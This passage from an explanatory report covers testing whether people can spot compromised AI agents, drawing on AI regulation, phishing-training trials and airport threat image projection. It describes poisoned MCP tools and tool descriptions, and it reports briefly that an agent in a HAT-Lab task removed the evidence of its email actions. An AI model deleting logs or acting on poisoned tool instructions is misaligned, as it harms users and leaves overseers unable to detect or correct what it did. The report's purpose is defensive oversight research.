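An ordinary user can reasonably do five of the eight acts without reading any code, and a sixth if the descriptions are short. Developers can also compare the installed code with the reviewed version and build approval prompts that show every input in full. Analysts can examine network records and work out how far an attack has spread. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP agent and tool in the organisation, with versions and patch history. With this inventory, an analyst who hears about version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp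 can find every computer that has it.

The shop has no security analyst, but its owner can still write down in advance where to cancel each key and whom to call for help. In a larger organisation, a manager shouldn't assign these tasks by job title alone, since experiments have given mixed results on whether experts notice more than non-experts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns the provider, usually the company that develops the system. As adopted in 2024, it requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

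- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

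Neither article's duties apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. An organisation preparing for 2027 should work from the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents with additions and deletions marked.

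Many agents will fall outside these rules. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, so an agent that ranks job applicants may be covered, while one that tells customers their delivery dates probably isn't. The boundary is still somewhat unclear. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

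The legal duties overlap with several of the eight acts, especially monitoring for anomalies, stopping the system and reporting. But the two articles don't mention poisoned tools or set a minimum detection rate. A deployer could send everyone on a course and keep the certificates without knowing whether anyone would notice an attack. The word "competence" is a good reason to test people, but the deployer chooses the test.

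### Other official guidance

Most official advice on agents is about system design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, logs that people can read, and tested procedures for responding to a compromised agent. They also recommend that the system's designers or operators decide when a person must approve an action, and that a person review any request to delete logs. Such a review would have helped in HAT-Lab's email task, where the agent removed the evidence. The agencies say little about training beyond advising organisations to "build AI literacy".

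The NSA's guidance on MCP contains no advice on training overseers. It recommends filtering outgoing connections and scanning the organisation's network for unapproved MCP servers, which are jobs for specialists.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, lists supply-chain vulnerabilities and the misuse of legitimate tools among its ten main risks for agents. Another entry is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which felipepenha, in *OWASP Top 10 Agentic*, summarises as deceiving operators into trusting an agent's output and approving risky actions. A trainer could use the list to choose attacks for an exercise, but would still have to work out how a person should respond to each one.

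The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, calls on organisations to define and assess the proficiency of the people who operate AI systems. It predates MCP and doesn't list skills specific to agents. Guest slides by Sotiropoulos on NIST's website list "Scaling Human Oversight" as a new risk of agents, but they aren't NIST guidance.

Singapore's framework for agents comes closest to requiring evidence that oversight works. IMDA, the government agency that wrote it, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether human oversight "remains effective over time". According to Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should also teach users to oversee agents and make sure users keep their foundational skills. Those skills matter for detection because an employee who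 no longer knows how to look up a delivery can't check the agent's answer.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Employers have trained people to recognise phishing for years, so there is much better evidence on that training than on any training for agent overseers. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in all.

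The trial had five groups of almost 4,000 people each. People in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw training material, either as a static page or as an interactive exercise with questions. The material gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was statistically significant, with 9.5% lower odds of clicking, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change in vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

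Employees also had to complete a general security course every year, but Ho and colleagues found no significant link between clicking and the time since someone last completed it. People who finished the course in the previous month did about as well as those who were more than a year behind. The researchers didn't assign course dates at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group.

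The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the material, and in a typical month about 10% did. More than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions.

People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who saw the exercise but didn't finish it. This could mean that the exercise works or that more careful people finish exercises. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who completed the static training did no better than those who didn't. However, an interactive session takes more effort to finish, because people have to answer every question. Completing it may therefore depend more on a person's motivation than scrolling to the end of a page does.

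The trial recorded whether employees clicked, which doesn't show whether they could tell phishing from genuine email. An employee who stopped opening links altogether would have had a perfect score, even if she ignored real messages about her shifts. The trial also didn't measure how many people reported the emails, though one early report can protect everyone else.

### Where simulated phishing did help

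Ho and colleagues also summarise more favourable studies. In laboratory experiments, people who received training in the middle of a simulated task became better at identifying phishing and remembered what they had learned for at least several days. Kumaraguru and colleagues, and later Hillman and colleagues, found that failure rates fell during programmes in real organisations. Neither study had an untrained control group, so the later emails may have been easier to recognise. Siadati and colleagues analysed eight months of results from a company with 19,000 employees and concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive emails. They estimated the effect with a statistical model because the company hadn't assigned training at random.

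Randomised trials have generally been less encouraging. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. In a later, smaller study, training helped modestly, but so did emails that only warned of consequences for future failures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that attacks exist.

Attention probably explains much of the difference between laboratory and workplace results. Volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on the training, while most hospital employees left within a minute. An organisation that wants its overseers to learn should set aside time for practice, as airports do, rather than show busy employees a web page after they make a mistake.

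The gains from training can fade quickly. In several studies that Ho and colleagues cite, people scored higher on security quizzes straight after training but lost the improvement within four to five months. In another study, it disappeared after one month.

### Planted images in baggage screening

Airports test their screeners during normal work. An X-ray machine with threat image projection occasionally adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that the machine displays a message when a screener finds a planted image, fails to find one within a set time, or reports a threat where the machine hasn't planted one.

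Planted threats give screeners practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. They also give the airport a record of how often each person detects them, like the records used in the studies of screeners' shifts and workloads. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to before airport screening, to a suggestion about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

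Screeners also train away from the checkpoint, using software whose exercises get harder as they improve. Schwaninger's research group found that this practice significantly improved detection of improvised bombs in hold baggage. Part of the benefit came from learning what unfamiliar objects look like in an X-ray. An agent's overseer has to learn similar things, such as what an instruction to the model looks like inside a tool description.

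The use of planted images in airport screening supports this kind of testing, but it is weaker evidence that the testing helps people catch real attacks. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can hardly measure whether its screeners now find more of them. The method also suits X-ray images particularly well because the whole threat is on the screen, whereas an AI agent's overseer may have to combine the user's request, a tool call and an earlier result before anything looks wrong.

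Anthropic's planted-command test shows that something similar is possible for agents. An organisation could occasionally plant such a command during normal work, then immediately tell the employee whether she caught it.

### No trial yet for agent overseers

No trial appears to have trained people to spot compromised agent tools and then measured whether they caught more. The closest evidence is Dissanayake's experiment, in which participants improved after feedback, but it had no untrained comparison group.

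HAT-Lab participants expressed caution afterwards, but this isn't proof of skill because nobody tested them again. An employee may intend to check every recipient, then stop after a week of harmless emails. Or she may reread the agent's answer when the evidence is in the tool call. To find out what people have learned, an examiner has to test them with a new compromise when they aren't expecting one.

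### How to run a sound test

A company could test whether a two-hour course helps its employees oversee agents by randomly assigning them to take the course before or after the test. During the test, both groups do their normal work with agents for a few weeks, and the examiner plants a compromise in a few sessions. For example, an agent's email call might have an extra recipient, or a tool's description might have changed since it was approved.

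Every planted compromise must leave evidence that the employee could find. If the examiner copied postmark-mcp exactly and gave people access only to the agent's conversation, they could not detect the compromise, and a score of zero would not measure their skill. Before the test, a few experienced people should try each case with the same screens and records to confirm that it can be solved.

The clean sessions should include some that look suspicious. Otherwise, a person could score well by objecting to anything unusual. For example, an honest server might have a rewritten description, or a customer might have asked for a copy to be sent to her husband. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) includes similar cases in a test of software detectors. These are harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop,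 which the detector should not flag.

Both groups need the same planted cases, with the order varied between people. At UC San Diego Health, the difference between the easiest and hardest emails was about 17 times the average effect of training. If one group got easier attacks, the difference in difficulty could completely hide or imitate a benefit from the course.

Employees should know that tests take place, but not when. UC San Diego Health followed this rule and also assured employees that their results wouldn't affect their employment. Five scores would answer the company's main questions:

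| Score | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Planted compromises that the person flagged, divided by all planted compromises |
| False alarms | Clean sessions that the person flagged, divided by all clean sessions |
| Correct identification | Planted compromises where the person also named the component or action at fault |
| Response time | Time from the first visible evidence to the report, and to disconnecting the tool |
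| Retention | The other four scores on new cases, one month and six months later |

An examiner measuring response time has to count the attacks a group missed. If a group catches two of ten attacks, both within a minute, its average time looks excellent although eight attacks are still running. It would be fairer to report the share of all attacks caught within 5 minutes, an hour and a day.

### Separating skill from caution

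Detection and false alarms combine into two further numbers. One is the sensitivity used in the studies of rare targets, z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is again a rate's position on the bell curve. Researchers usually write it d′ and pronounce it "d-prime". The other is the response criterion, written c, which puts a number on how much evidence the person wants before flagging a session:

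c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the person flags clean sessions as often as compromised ones, and a higher value means the person tells the two apart better. A positive c means the person is reluctant to flag anything, while a negative c means they flag readily.

Suppose an employee sees 400 sessions, 20 of them with a planted compromise:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
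|---|---|---|---|
| Planted compromise | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Clean session | 19 | 361 | 380 |

Her detection rate is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, and her false-alarm rate is 19 ÷ 380, or 5%. Since z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, d′ is about 1.4 and c is about 0.95. She can tell the two kinds of session apart reasonably well, but she needs a lot of evidence before she flags one.

Suppose a frightening presentation makes her more willing to flag sessions without teaching her anything. If her false-alarm rate rises to 20% and d′ stays the same, the formula gives a detection rate of about 71%, but she would also interrupt 76 clean sessions instead of 19. A company that counted only caught attacks would wrongly conclude that the presentation had nearly doubled her skill. The company might accept the extra interruptions if a missed attack would be disastrous, but it should know that she has become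 more cautious and no better at telling attacks from clean sessions.

The formulas don't work for a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. To avoid this, researchers commonly add half a case to each of the four cells in the table before calculating the rates. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width for clean and compromised sessions, so d′ is an approximation, and the company should report the two original rates beside it.

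### How many cases a test needs

Twenty planted compromises are too few to judge one employee precisely. With 8 of 20 caught, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 22% to 61% (Wilson's method). The interval for her false-alarm rate is much narrower, about 3% to 8%, because it comes from 380 sessions. The interval for d′ is roughly 0.8 to 2.0.

A colleague who caught 12 of the 20, or 60%, might not be any better at detection, because a difference of four cases could easily arise by chance. Results from a test this small can help an employee see which attacks she missed, but a manager shouldn't use them to rank people.

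Comparing two groups takes more cases. Suppose untrained employees catch 15% of planted compromises and the company wants to know whether its course doubles this to 30%. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real, the number of planted cases in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70] ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

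The first two numbers come from the chosen significance level and power. The company therefore needs about 236 planted cases in total, plus the clean sessions around them.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, as they would be if each of 118 people in a group saw one. Several cases given to the same person provide less information, because someone who misses one is more likely to miss the next. If each person saw five, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, each group would need about 166 cases, 40% more, and so 34 people. Treating one person's five results as independent would overstate the evidence.

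Showing a smaller benefit requires a far larger test. If the course raised detection only from 15% to 16.7%, the same 1.7 points that separated the phishing groups, the company would need about 7,200 planted cases per group. Few organisations could run that test. If an organisation finds no significant difference with 118 cases, a doubling of detection is less likely, but the course may still have a smaller benefit.

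### When compromises are too common

The most convenient tests contain far more attacks than real work does. If 5% of sessions contain a planted compromise, a test needs 2,360 sessions per group to include 118 cases in each. At 0.1%, it would need 118,000 per group. A company has little choice but to use a higher prevalence in tests, and it has to be careful about what it concludes from the results.

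In the worked example, about 30% of the employee's alarms were correct, but fewer than 1% would be correct if one session in 1,000 were compromised. Her detection rate would probably fall too. If she became stricter because compromises were rare, flagging only 1% of clean sessions, and d′ stayed at 1.4, she would catch about 17% of compromises instead of 40%.

A company can reduce this problem by spreading the planted cases over several months. It can also give some people fewer planted cases than others and compare the results. Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report an attack more than their ability to tell attacks from normal behavior, so d′, which measures that ability, should carry over from a test to normal work better than the detection rate does. Nobody has checked this for agent oversight.

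### When people learn the test

People who practise on the same few attacks may learn to recognise only those attacks. If every planted email goes to an address ending in the same strange domain, employees will soon look only for that domain. They will score well but still miss a lookalike of a real supplier's address. People trained entirely on the fake prerequisites on ClawHub could develop the same problem.

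The test cases therefore have to differ from the training cases. *Prompt-Injection Probes* splits its pools of 80 harmless sentences into separate halves for training and testing, so that a detector can't succeed by memorising them. Researchers who evaluate screener training likewise recommend testing with bags and weapons that the trainees haven't seen before. For agent overseers, at least some test cases should use a different kind of attack, not just different names and addresses. For example, if the course covered poisoned tool descriptions, the test could include a false tool result.

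Clues can also come from the test itself. Employees may notice that planted requests arrive on the first Monday of the month, take slightly longer to load or never mention a real customer. Colleagues also talk, so once one person has reported a case, the examiner should assume that others in the office know about it. Varying the timing helps. The examiner can also ask people afterwards what made them suspicious, because anyone who answers "it looked like one of the tests" has recognised the examiner's habits without learning anything about attackers.

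### Keeping live drills safe

A drill in a real workplace can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The planted tool should handle only invented data and send it to a computer the company controls. Any credential it requests should be a decoy that opens nothing, which also lets an employee practise revoking it without cutting off the shop's real email. Software outside the agent should block dangerous actions, because the model might not refuse them. Nobody should publish a drill on a public registry, where strangers' agents may install it. AIR says about 26,000 agents installed its test skill.

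Security software complicates drills too. UC San Diego Health had to create exceptions to stop its email system from blocking the simulated phishing. It set them up incorrectly for one control cohort in each of two months, and the system quarantined nearly all the messages to those cohorts. In two other months, Microsoft's automated link checker opened some of the links, and the researchers had to remove its clicks from the data. With agents, an exception for a fake malicious tool could let a real one through, so the exception should cover only the exact version of the fake tool and expire when the drill ends.

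The greatest danger of drills is that people will mistake a real attack for one. Employees may assume that a suspicious request is a test, and security staff may dismiss a report for the same reason. Someone on duty needs a complete list of the planted cases and has to check every report against it immediately. Airport X-ray machines do this check for screeners and alert them when a threat they reported wasn't a planted image. A report that matches no planted case may describe a real attack, so the company should be ready to disconnect the tool and begin its incident response within minutes.
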